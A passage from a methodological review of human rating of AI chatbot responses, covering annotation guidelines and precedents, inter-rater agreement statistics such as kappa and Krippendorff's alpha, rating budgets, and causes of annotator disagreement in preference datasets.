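| Comments: verdicts that matched the moderators' | 50.8% | 61.7% |
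| Comments: median Fleiss' kappa | −0.105 | 0.328 |

Workers given rules agreed slightly less often than expected by chance, and workers given precedents agreed more often in both tasks. But a kappa of 0.131 is still poor, and individual values can vary widely with five workers and six cases in a batch. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant only for the comments.

Chen and Zhang also asked the workers who saw precedents for their own decisions, separate from the verdicts determined by the precedents. These free decisions matched the communities' only 53.7% of the time for the conflicts and 47.9% for the comments, and they were much less consistent with one another. Showing workers relevant examples therefore did little by itself, and the improvement came from using the precedents to determine the verdict.

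Binding precedents can produce agreement without good judgement, so the consistency figures should be read with care. Suppose the program retrieves ten past comments, of which moderators removed seven, and two workers each mark five of the ten as precedents at random. Each worker has about a 92% chance of ending up with "remove", so they will agree about 85% of the time. Two workers who reject all ten will always agree. Chen and Zhang's workers disagreed about which cases were precedents, with a kappa slightly below zero in both tasks, even while their verdicts became more consistent. Some of that consistency probably came from the lists, but it can't all have, because copying the most similar cases got at most half the answers right and the workers did better. Choosing precedents at random from the same lists would show how much the workers contributed.

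The study used the communities' decisions as the standard throughout, and most of the workers were strangers to those communities. In a revised version, Chen and Zhang recruited only people who said they visited one of the communities. For a task about toxic comments, they grouped workers by whether they had seen such comments or been the target of them. A project could go further and keep separate precedents for each group, which would make each group more consistent without forcing all of them to follow the same standard.

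### Revising guidelines and training workers

Researchers often improve guidelines by trying them out, and agreement usually rises when they do. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two of the researchers classified mistakes in three batches of learners' writing, discussing their disagreements and revising the guidelines after each batch. They chose the same type of error 63% of the time in the first batch, 69% in the second and 76% in the third. Some of this rise may have come from practice and from getting to know each other's thinking, rather than from the revisions. A crowd worker who reads the finished guidelines once, and can't discuss them with the person who wrote them, may benefit much less.

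Training may also change ratings even when the guidelines stay nearly the same. Two companies managed the workers for HelpSteer3. One company's workers tended to call a response "better", while the other's, who handled questions in languages other than English, more often said "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suspect that the first company trained its workers, explicitly or implicitly, to give firmer judgements. But they point out that the multilingual questions may have been easier, which would have left smaller differences between responses. If training is the cause, a project that publishes only its written guidelines leaves out part of the instructions its workers received.

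More structure doesn't guarantee consensus either. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) reports a study in which pairs of people used 12 guidelines to label sentences as subjective or objective. In one version, the researchers removed all mention of the two labels so that people had to work with the guidelines instead of jumping to an answer. This took longer, and the pairs still found it hard to agree. However, the method lets a project see which guidelines people interpret differently.

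Workers will also read only so much. *To Err Is Human; To Annotate, SILICON?* (2024) recommends concise guidelines for people, who lose attention, and more explicit ones for language models, which can't ask for clarification. Chen and Zhang add that people overlook individual guidelines when there are too many, so their decisions drift from the written standard. A 300-page set of guidelines is therefore a doubtful model for a task that pays by the item.

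### Whose values the agreement reflects

One might object that detailed instructions increase agreement only because workers apply the instruction writer's values instead of their own, which leaves their disagreement unresolved.

*Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity* (2024) compared labels for toxic language that people gave with and without written criteria. Two sets of labels agreed more when both were given with criteria than when neither was, as in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, but they agreed least when only one was. If the criteria had only made people more careful, careful labels should have matched careless ones at least as well as careless ones matched each other, so the criteria must have changed what people were judging.

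The objection is right about what instructions can do, but whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. *SILICON* defends prescriptive instructions for research that measures a precisely defined concept, where workers' own definitions would interfere with the measurement. The same reasoning applies to a company that enforces a content policy. Röttger and colleagues point out that written guidelines also let outsiders read the standard and argue with it.

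Vague instructions don't protect workers' values, because the resulting ratings mix the values of whoever accepted the task with each person's guess about what the question means. Some of those values are also not worth protecting. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which people who were not Black were more likely to rate African American English as toxic, and in which targeted instructions reduced racial bias but didn't eliminate it.

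The objection does hold against a project that claims to speak for the public, because such a project can't write a standard, teach workers to apply it and then present their agreement as public support. The kappa of 0.78 in the hate speech experiment shows that people understood the guidelines, but they could have understood unfair guidelines just as well.

A project can give detailed instructions about the question without telling workers how to answer it. It can explain how to read "appropriate to you", which facts to assume and which end of the scale is bad. One test of an instruction is whether two people with opposite values could both follow it and still give opposite ratings. An explanation of the scale passes, but the rule that ties go to the shorter response fails, at least for a worker who likes long answers.

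A project can also measure how much its workers' values differ from the written standard. Chen and Zhang added one question to collect both a free decision and a verdict based on precedents. A prescriptive project could do the same by asking workers for their own opinion before they apply the guidelines. If the two answers usually match, the objection has little force for that project. If they don't, the answers at least show how many workers the guidelines overrule.

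### The mobile game under both kinds of instructions

The specific answer to the mobile game owner names laws that may apply. The former contract negotiator gave it a 5 for appropriateness. A second worker might give it a 2 because he thinks a chatbot shouldn't encourage a business owner to do without a lawyer.

Descriptive instructions might read: "Imagine that you sent this message. How appropriate would you find this response? There is no right answer." Under these instructions, both ratings are valid. The project learns that people disagree about this answer, and with enough workers it could estimate how many people agree with the negotiator. It shouldn't try to change either worker's rating, but it could ask for a reason, since a 2 from someone who finds the list of laws confusing would mean something else.

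The project could base prescriptive instructions on the views of Cheong's legal experts, who mostly favoured informing users without telling them what to do. The guideline might require at least a 4 if the response names relevant laws and advises the user to check them with a lawyer, and at most a 2 if it recommends a particular course of action. Suppose the two workers still give a 5 and a 2 because the response opens by admitting that the AI is not a lawyer. The negotiator takes this as advice to consult one. The second worker doesn't, and he chooses a low score because the guideline doesn't cover that situation. The project adds a sentence about such disclaimers, and the two now agree. The second worker still thinks the chatbot shouldn't have answered, but his rating no longer reflects that view.

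HelpSteer3's detailed guidelines would not help with requests for legal advice, which Wang and colleagues tell workers to flag and skip.

With Case Law Grounding, the workers would instead compare the mobile game with past cases. The program might retrieve a case about a parent who wants a refund for a child's in-game purchases, just because both mention games. Chen and Zhang propose letting workers correct for this by supplying examples that differ on the feature that matters, such as whether the company sells user data. A larger gap is that someone has to decide the first cases without precedents. Chen and Zhang suggest choosing clear but somewhat controversial cases and having the community settle them, for instance by deliberation and a vote. If the mobile game were one of these first cases, the second worker's 2 would count as a vote against the specific answer. His rating would become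 an error only if he lost and then gave the same kind of answer a 2 in later cases.

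## Measuring agreement between workers

The negotiator rates the specific answer 5 and the second worker rates it 2, but one disagreement doesn't show whether a project's workers usually agree. Researchers therefore compare ratings of many responses and summarize the agreement in a single figure. They can choose from several such figures, which can differ greatly for the same ratings.

### Agreement and chance

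The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two workers give the same answer. If two workers mark 100 responses as acceptable or unacceptable and agree on 80, their raw agreement is 80%, whether they accept about half of the responses or nearly all of them.

| | Balanced pair | Lenient pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 40 | 78 |
| Both reject | 40 | 2 |
| Only one worker accepts | 10 | 10 |
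| Only the other worker accepts | 10 | 10 |
| Raw agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 79% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for agreement that would occur by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Each worker in the balanced pair accepts half of the responses. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 25% and both reject 25%, so $p_e$ is 0.50 and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. The lenient workers each accept 88%, so by chance they would both accept 77.44% and both reject 1.44%. That makes $p_e$ 0.7888 and kappa 0.0112 / 0.2112, or about 0.05.

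A kappa of 0.60 means that the balanced pair achieved 60% of the agreement possible beyond chance, not that 60% of their verdicts are correct. The lenient pair's kappa of 0.05 means that one worker's verdict barely helps predict the other's. When one of them rejects a response, the other also rejects it in 2 cases out of 12, or 17%, compared with 12% of all responses. A project that wants to find unacceptable responses can't rely on this pair.

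But a low kappa doesn't prove that the workers were careless. If nearly all the responses are fine, workers have few chances to show that they can recognise a bad one. The pair's 80% agreement is also real, since both workers think most of the responses are acceptable. Ideally, a project should publish the four counts so that anyone can calculate both kappa and the percentage agreement.

The same effect occurs in real data. In the hate speech experiment, the workers who gave their personal view agreed 73.9% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.20, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement.

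Some researchers prefer a prevalence-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which replaces $p_e$ with a fixed 50% when there are two possible answers. PABAK then equals $2p_o - 1$, so both pairs in the example get 0.60. This removes the distortion from lopsided answers, but it also hides that the lenient pair failed to agree on what to reject. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) reports 92.6% agreement among three experts and an average PABAK of 0.853, which is nearly the same result on a different scale.

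### Near misses on a five-point scale

Ordinary kappa gives a disagreement between scores of 4 and 5 the same weight as one between 1 and 5. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the scores.

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of responses to which one worker gives $i$ and the other gives $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two workers each use every score from 1 to 5 for 20 of 100 responses, and they agree on 60. Ordinary kappa is 0.50, no matter how far apart they are on the other 40. If they are one point apart on those 40, the average squared gap is 0.4, compared with 4 by chance, and weighted kappa is 0.90. If every disagreement is between a 1 and a 5, the average squared gap is 6.4 and weighted kappa is −0.60, which is much worse than chance.

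Squared differences between scores don't suit every purpose. If a project counts a score of 4 or higher as acceptance, workers who give 3 and 4 disagree about acceptance, while workers who give 4 and 5 agree, yet both pairs add the same amount to the measured disagreement.

Cohen's kappa also requires two workers, or two fixed groups, who judged the same items. In the judgement task, cases go to workers at random, so most workers never see most cases. Krippendorff's alpha can handle any number of workers and any pattern of missing ratings.

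$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}, \qquad D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_u m_u\,\bar d_u$$

In this formula, $m_u$ is the number of ratings for response $u$, $\bar d_u$ is the average disagreement between pairs of those ratings, and $n$ is the total number of ratings. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the whole set, including ratings of different responses. A response with only one rating is excluded because it has no second rating to compare.

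| | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific answer | 5 | 4 | – |
| Refusal | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Follow-up question | – | 4 | 5 |
| Content warning | 3 | – | – |

The content warning has only one rating, a 3, so it is excluded, which leaves seven ratings. If disagreement is measured by squared differences, $D_o$ is 0.86, $D_e$ is 5.14 and alpha is 0.83.

Squared gaps assume that every step on the scale is the same size. The ordinal version of alpha, designed for ordered scales, uses only the order of the scores and measures the distance between two of them by how many ratings lie between them. If $n_g$ is the number of times that workers gave score $g$, the disagreement between scores $c$ and $k$ is

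$$\delta(c,k) = \left(\sum_{g=c}^{k} n_g - \frac{n_c+n_k}{2}\right)^2$$

For the same seven ratings, ordinal alpha is only 0.67. Because no 3s remain, going from 4 to 5 now counts as much as going from 2 to 4. Seven ratings are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the difference shows why a paper that reports "alpha" should specify which version.

### One worker and the average of many

All these figures describe individual workers, but projects usually average several workers' ratings. *k-Rater Reliability* (Wong and Paritosh, 2022) argues that researchers who publish averages but report only the agreement between individuals understate the reliability of their data.

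How much averaging helps depends on two sources of variation in the ratings. $V_b$ is the variance between responses, because some are better than others, and $V_w$ is the variance between workers who rate the same response. The reliability of a single rating, called the intraclass correlation or ICC, is $r_1 = V_b/(V_b+V_w)$. Averaging $k$ independent ratings divides $V_w$ by $k$ and leaves $V_b$ unchanged, which gives the Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of the average.

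$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1+(k-1)\,r_1}$$

If the reliability of one worker is 0.30, the average of five workers has a reliability of 1.5 / 2.2, or about 0.68, and the average of ten has 3.0 / 3.7, or about 0.81. Reaching 0.90 would take 21 workers. The reliability of an average depends on the number of ratings per response rather than the total number of workers, so even *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025), with 468 human raters, could have unreliable averages if few people rated each response.

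Wong and Paritosh tested the formula on an old benchmark of 353 word pairs. In each of two rounds, they collected 13 similarity ratings per pair from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Single ratings from the two rounds had an alpha of 0.574, while averages of 13 had an alpha of 0.940. The formula predicted this rise closely from only two ratings per pair. However, it applies only to averages, and Wong and Paritosh know of no equivalent for majority votes.

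They recommend reporting both figures because agreement between individuals shows how well the rating process works, while the reliability of the average shows how much others can rely on the resulting data. Reporting both also addresses the concern that a project could hide poor guidelines by hiring more people.

The formula assumes that workers' errors are independent. If all the workers overlook mistakes in confident prose, as many did in the study by Hosking and colleagues, hiring more of them will make the average rating more reliable but no more valid, because the shared bias will remain.

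Using the formula also means treating all disagreement about a response as noise. But hiring more workers doesn't help when an average of 3 comes from five 1s and five 5s. If the public is split evenly between 1 and 5, the average of 100 workers' scores will nearly always fall between 2.6 and 3.4, so the misleading 3 only becomes more stable. The project needs to publish how many workers gave each score, because no reliability figure for the average will show the split.

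### Published figures

In published studies, agreement between people rating AI output ranges from poor to nearly perfect. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports low kappas for two large preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people rated responses almost identically.

Other studies asked raters quite different questions. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, Petrova and Burden (2026) had workers score chatbots' behaviour under pressure. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses are. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students choose between responses, and *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare the output of AI systems that propose research ideas.

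| Source | What people judged | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, MultiPref | Which of two responses is better, and by how much | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
| Zhang and colleagues, HelpSteer2 | Gap between the helpfulness scores of two responses | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | Similarity of two responses in meaning | Ordinal alpha | 0.329 |
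| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* | Similarity of the same responses in form | Ordinal alpha | 0.606 |
| Petrova and Burden | A chatbot's behaviour, from 1 to 5 | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| AlpacaFarm | Which of two responses is better | One worker's match with the majority of three others | About 66% |
| Jin and colleagues | Which of two responses is better, or a tie | Raw agreement between two people | 76.7% to 80.0% |
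| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Which of two outputs is better, or a tie | Raw agreement between two people | 44.0% |
| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | The same comparisons | Share without opposite preferences | 90.0% |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | AI responses | Average correlation between two people | 0.967 |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | The same responses | ICC for the average of nine people | 0.996 |

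Agreement rates depend on how ties are counted, so these studies should not be ranked by their results. *Distill, Debate, Discover* reports both 44.0% and 90.0% agreement for the same people. The lower figure treats it as a disagreement when one person prefers an output and the other calls a tie, while the higher one counts only opposite preferences as disagreement. Even 90.0% is only slightly higher than random answers could produce. If two people each called half of the pairs ties at random and split the rest evenly between the two sides, they would choose opposite winners one time in eight and score 87.5% on the same measure.

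Correlation does not measure differences in strictness. If one worker always scores responses two points higher than another, their scores still have a perfect correlation of 1.

The ICC of 0.996 applies to an average of nine ratings. The Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.965 for one person, which is still very high for judgements of AI responses. Averaging makes much more difference when individual agreement is low. Wong and Paritosh note that quadratic weighted kappa is equivalent to the ICC, so HelpSteer2's kappa of 0.389 for individuals would correspond to roughly 0.76 for an average of five. A reader who saw only the 0.76 might conclude that HelpSteer2's workers agreed better than Petrova and Burden's.

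Agreement also depends on who the raters are and what they are asked. Jin and colleagues consider their agreement high because earlier work commonly reported 60% to 75%. But their three judges were all native Chinese speakers with research interests in computer science, so they may have had more similar tastes than a random crowd. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity*, one group rated the same pairs for both form and meaning, and alpha was almost twice as high for form. Presumably it is easier to see that both responses are numbered lists than to decide whether they make the same point.

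Some projects also remove items that raters disagreed on before publishing their data. The original HelpSteer2 release left out items with high disagreement, while Zhang and colleagues included them. Researchers who report an agreement figure should state what they excluded.

### Easy cases and hard cases

The choice of items can change agreement as much as the choice of workers. Petrova and Burden, of the recruitment platform Prolific, test how AI models behave when honesty or safety has a downside. In one scenario, a model criticises the finances of a user's business, and the user then cites experience with a startup accelerator to make it back down. An LLM judge scored the models' behaviour from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). To check its scores, the researchers recruited 50 workers who specialised in AI and had five of them rate each of 50 conversations on the same scale.

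The sample, chosen by the LLM judge's scores, had 12 clear passes, 8 clear failures and 30 borderline cases. The workers' alpha was 0.73, and two workers' scores for the same conversation were within one point of each other 85.8% of the time. Workers agreed most on failures, where the standard deviation of scores was 0.33, and least on borderline cases, where it was 1.01. For passes it was 0.67.

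The same workers could look reliable or unreliable depending on this mix of conversations, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose failures average 1.5 and passes average 4.5. In a test with equal numbers of each, the variance is 2.25 between conversations and only about 0.28 between workers, which gives a reliability of about 0.89. Now suppose the test contains only borderline cases, half averaging 3 and half averaging 4. The variance between conversations falls to 0.25, the variance between workers rises to about 1.02, and reliability drops to about 0.20. The averages are invented, but the variances between workers are based on the spreads Petrova and Burden measured.

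Part of the difference in spread is unavoidable. Workers who think a response is terrible can't score it below 1, so their scores cluster there even if some think it worse than others do. Scores in the middle can differ in both directions. But people plausibly also disagree more about borderline behaviour, and a repository of precedents needs these borderline cases. Including obvious refusals of obviously dangerous requests would raise alpha, but they would be little help in deciding hard cases.

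Petrova and Burden had a separate group of 100 workers rate 100 scenarios for realism, again with five workers per scenario. The workers answered five questions, including whether the scenario was plausible and whether the user's intent was clear. The average rating across the questions was 4.10 out of 5, and the standard deviation for each question was between 0.42 and 0.57. With scenarios this similar in quality, alpha could be very low even if the workers rarely differed by more than a point, much like the kappa of the lenient pair.

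A general threshold for good agreement, such as 0.7, makes little sense because a project can raise its agreement score by adding easy items at both ends of the scale, without making workers' judgements of the hard items more dependable. Reporting agreement separately for easy and borderline cases would prevent this.

### The same worker twice

Two workers can disagree because their views differ or because one or both are inconsistent. If a worker rates the same response again later, any change in the rating must come from that worker.

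*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports 68% consistency after three days. Ignoring ties, this is the rate expected from a worker who has a usual choice for each pair and makes it 80% of the time. The worker gives the same answer both times by making the usual choice twice or departing from it twice, so the expected consistency is $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two different workers with the same usual choices and the same rate of lapses would also agree 68% of the time. Finding 68% agreement between workers on such a task would therefore not be evidence that their values differed.

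Because slight preferences were so inconsistent, the researchers tested their models only on comparisons where people found one response much better. But they had only 29 repeated slight preferences, so the true rate of consistency could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. Discarding slight preferences may also discard information, since someone who switches between two equally good responses is arguably reporting indifference correctly.

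People in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity* were much more consistent over time. When they rated some pairs of responses again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But they agreed poorly with one another about similarity in meaning, perhaps because each had a firm but different idea of what it means for two responses to say the same thing. These two results aren't quite comparable, though, because staying within one point on a five-point scale is easy, and a worker who rated every pair 3 would always do it. Calculating alpha for the repeated ratings as well would show whether people were more consistent with themselves than with each other.

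Labels show some inconsistency even in tasks that depend less on personal taste. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted the same news texts by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had an alpha of about 0.80. It would be unreasonable to expect a higher alpha from different people judging whether legal advice is appropriate.

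Repeat ratings can't show that a consistent worker is right. Someone who reads the harm scale backwards will probably do so both times. The delay between ratings is a compromise, because workers may remember their answers after an hour and may have changed their minds after a month. The method also requires control over who rates what. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that companies collecting preferences from ordinary chatbot users can't make them judge the same responses again, whereas paid workers will do so for the price of a few extra ratings.

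### More cases or more workers per case

A project that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one worker judge each of 1,000 cases or 20 workers judge each of 50. Assigning more workers to each case shows how their opinions divide on it but covers fewer situations.

For precedents, a handful of workers is often too few. Suppose exactly half the public would accept a response. If five workers judge it, there is a 37.5% chance that they will split 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, which would look like a clear majority. With 20 workers, the chance of a split of 16 to 4 or wider is about 1%.

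Comparing two AI models can also take more ratings than researchers usually collect. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) fitted a statistical model to real ratings, for example of toxic comments, and used it to simulate a crowd's ratings. They also simulated a model A, whose ratings matched the crowd's distribution, and a model B, whose ratings departed from it slightly. Then they varied the number of items and ratings per item to see when a significance test could detect that A was better.

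Homan and colleagues found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few to compare models. With 1,000 items, detecting a difference in the models' average error took at least 25 ratings per item. But when they counted how many items each model won by being closer to the crowd, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item, because a slightly more accurate average for an item rarely changes which model wins it.

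A later study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), was more encouraging about the total number of ratings needed. It found that, for every dataset tested, 1,000 ratings or fewer could be enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten ratings per item.

Both studies treated ratings of different items as independent. In practice, a strict worker who rates 20 comments makes all 20 look worse, so her ratings are not 20 separate pieces of evidence. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who gave each rating. In one of their datasets, DICES, the same 123 people rated all 350 chatbot conversations for safety. In another, comments were rated for toxicity in batches of 20, with the same workers rating a whole batch. The table gives the smallest budget they tried that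 was enough to tell a good simulated model from one with 30% of its responses randomly altered.

| Data and measure | Ignoring who gave each rating | Tracking workers across items |
|---|---|---|
| DICES, average error | 1,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 1,000 ratings, 100 per conversation |
| DICES, accuracy on the most common label | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation | 5,000 ratings, 40 per conversation |
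| Toxicity, average error | 500 ratings, 9 per comment | 1,000 ratings, 20 per comment |
| Toxicity, accuracy on the most common label | 500 ratings, 1 per comment | 2,500 ratings, 1 per comment |

Tracking workers never reduced the number of ratings required and sometimes raised it fivefold. The best number of workers per item depended heavily on the measure. One rating per comment may be best for finding only the most common label for toxic comments, but capturing the whole range of opinion takes many more.

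These results don't transfer directly to a case repository. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 100 per conversation covers only ten conversations. That is enough in a simulation where the worse model's errors occur at random across conversations. But a real model may give good legal advice to adults and fail only when the user is a child, and ten conversations might not include a child.

A repository could instead collect five ratings for every case and pay for more only where the workers disagree. It would need to add workers even when only one of the five disagrees. Stopping whenever at least four agreed would miss 37.5% of the evenly divided cases, compared with about 6% if it stopped only when all five agreed.

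## Why workers disagree about the same response

Extra ratings show how workers divide over a disputed case, but not why. The negotiator could give the specific answer to the mobile game owner a 5 and the second worker could give it a 2 for at least five reasons, and the project should handle each one differently.

| Cause | How it could lead to the 2 | What the project should do |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | He clicked without reading the list of laws | Remove the rating |
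| Unclear case | The message doesn't mention children, so he assumed that only adults play and saw no use for a law about children's privacy | Add the missing fact and ask again |
| Different reading of the task | He rated what a company should allow, while the negotiator rated what she would like to receive | Reword the question |
| Taste | He dislikes long lists | Keep the rating, but not as evidence that the answer is wrong for others |
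| Values | He thinks a chatbot shouldn't encourage business owners to do without a lawyer | Keep the rating and report the split |

Workers can disagree for several reasons at once, and taste and values overlap. Taste here means what suits the worker personally, while values are views about what a chatbot should do for people in general. A worker who dislikes long lists of laws because such lists give readers false confidence is expressing some of both.

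### Disputes about ordinary requests

Zhang and colleagues, who reported the low kappas for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, also studied what workers disagreed about in these two datasets. Most of the requests came from real chatbot users.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of responses | About 10,000 | About 12,000 |
| Workers per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Task | Choose the better response or a tie, and mark a preference as slight or significant | Score each response from 1 to 5 |
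| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs with strong preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |

A pair counts as diverging if workers preferred different responses and at least one had a strong preference. In HelpSteer2, a preference is strong if the worker's scores for the two responses differ by two or more points. MultiPref has more diverging pairs, but HelpSteer2 has more pairs in which workers strongly preferred opposite responses, so which group disagreed more depends on the definition of disagreement.

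These shares don't prove that workers held different views. Suppose four workers all prefer the same response, but each picks the wrong one by accident 10% of the time. About 34% of pairs would then have at least one dissenter. The definition excludes pairs that nobody felt strongly about, which should remove many close calls, but a pair still qualifies if it has one strong preference and one accidental click the other way. Strong preferences on both sides are harder to explain as accidents.

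To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up a list of ten.

| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Told to pretend to be a database server, one response describes the server and the other acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
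| Format | How to lay out a comparison of two styles of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of the poem "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible | 4% | 4% |
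| Complying or refusing | Whether to help design a video game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise that Latinos are privileged | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | An answer that names an unsuitable algorithm for a maths problem | 14% | 24% |

The percentages in each column add up to about 160 because a pair can have more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues class length, format, aesthetic taste and complexity as response style. The next four causes belong to refusals.

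Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset to see whether they would name the same causes. Their kappa was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, which gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. Because the researchers disagreed a fair amount about the causes, a difference of a few points between two rows of the table means little.

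On this list, "errors" refers to mistakes in the responses, which one worker may miss and another may notice or take more seriously. The list does not include carelessness by workers. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences and not from workers' mistakes, since factors such as length, complexity and unclear requests influence over 75% of them. The coding does not fully support this conclusion, because the coders looked at two responses and worked out why someone might prefer either one. Almost any two responses differ in length, so a random click can also look like a preference for the shorter one. It would help to code pairs on which workers agreed and see whether length and format differ less often in those pairs.

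The coding shows that a sensible person could usually have preferred either response when workers disagreed, so not every minority vote should be treated as an error. Standard reward models nonetheless score one response higher in these pairs about as decisively as in pairs that workers agree on.

The share of disagreement that concerns taste also depends on what users ask. The coders found no disputes about safety or kinds of refusal in their HelpSteer2 pairs, but these were common in MultiPref. The templates in Feng and colleagues' judgement task differ in length, format and whether they refuse, so a split between workers who prefer the refusal and workers who prefer the specific answer would fit several rows of the table.

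Disagreement depends on the responses as well as the requests, because workers can't reveal different values by choosing between responses that express the same ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith, while others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, workers can only disagree about which is better worded.

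The Meta researchers had 21 language models answer 60 everyday prompts to test how much the responses varied in the values they expressed. They used two dimensions from research on values around the world. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from "survival" values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to individual self-expression. When they drew four responses from a model in the usual way, on average only 15% of the sets contained a response with traditional values, and 30% contained one with survival values. When they asked for four responses representing diverse values in a single request, these shares rose to 60% and 53%. A project that draws its responses in the usual way may therefore find mostly disagreements about style, even if its workers hold different values.

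### OpenAI's survey on contested questions

In August 2025, OpenAI published a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. The participants, who could all read English, each ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts. OpenAI wrote the prompts and responses to bring out different values, and most of the responses were meant to represent different opinions.

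OpenAI tested whether people agreed with its Model Spec, a document that describes how its models should behave, without asking them to read it. People ranked responses, a language model ranked the same responses according to the document, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings. They agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but the rankings differed on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

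The 80% measures how well people agreed with a model's reading of a document, not how well they agreed with each other. The model had trained on data about human preferences, which may have brought its ranking closer to theirs. Some of the comparisons were also probably easy. On the question about beef, most workers ranked the balanced response above the two that took a strong position. A few such comparisons in every set would raise the figure even if people were divided about the rest. OpenAI focused on preferences the crowd shared and left disagreement within it for later research.

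### CoVal's criteria

Hitzig and colleagues studied that disagreement in CoVal, using the prompts and judgements from the same survey. CoVal records each worker's ranking of the responses along with the worker's criteria, which are written statements of what a good response to a particular prompt should do or avoid.

1. The worker ranks the four responses.
2. The worker sees six ready-made criteria and rates each from −10 to +10. A positive number means that the response should do this, and a negative one that it should avoid it. The size shows how much the worker cares.
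3. The worker can write more criteria and rate those too. Other workers don't see them, so each has only one rating.

The researchers then used language models to remove criteria that were useless ("I like this"), unclear, irrelevant or contradictory, such as "be neutral and take a position on one side". About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

The full version of CoVal keeps all the criteria, including those that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asks for no moral or religious commentary unless the user requests it, while another asks for relevant Islamic context. Someone who reads only the rankings would have to guess that workers disagreed about this.

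The core version has up to four criteria per prompt, and about 95% of prompts have four. A language model, with human review, rewrites the criteria as positive instructions, merges duplicates and picks the compatible criteria with the highest average ratings. For the polygyny prompt, the core version keeps a neutral tone, cited economic facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies, but drops the religious context. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among their workers.

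Even these selected criteria can conflict. One parent asks for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. The core criteria call for a neutral tone without personal opinions, but also for affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones, which a parent with conservative religious beliefs wouldn't consider neutral.

To score a response on the full version, the researchers add up a contribution from every criterion it satisfies. If $\bar w_i$ is the average rating of criterion $i$, $n_i$ is the number of workers who rated it, and $S$ is the set of criteria that the response satisfies, then

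$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \bar w_i \, n_i^{1/4}}{\text{highest achievable sum}}$$

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria with more ratings, but the extra weight grows slowly. The example below shows the sums for the mobile game, using invented criteria.

| Criterion | Average rating | Workers | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names laws that may apply | +6 | 16 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
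| Asks whether children play the game | +8 | 1 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Recommends a particular course of action | −5 | 16 | −5 × 2 = −10 |

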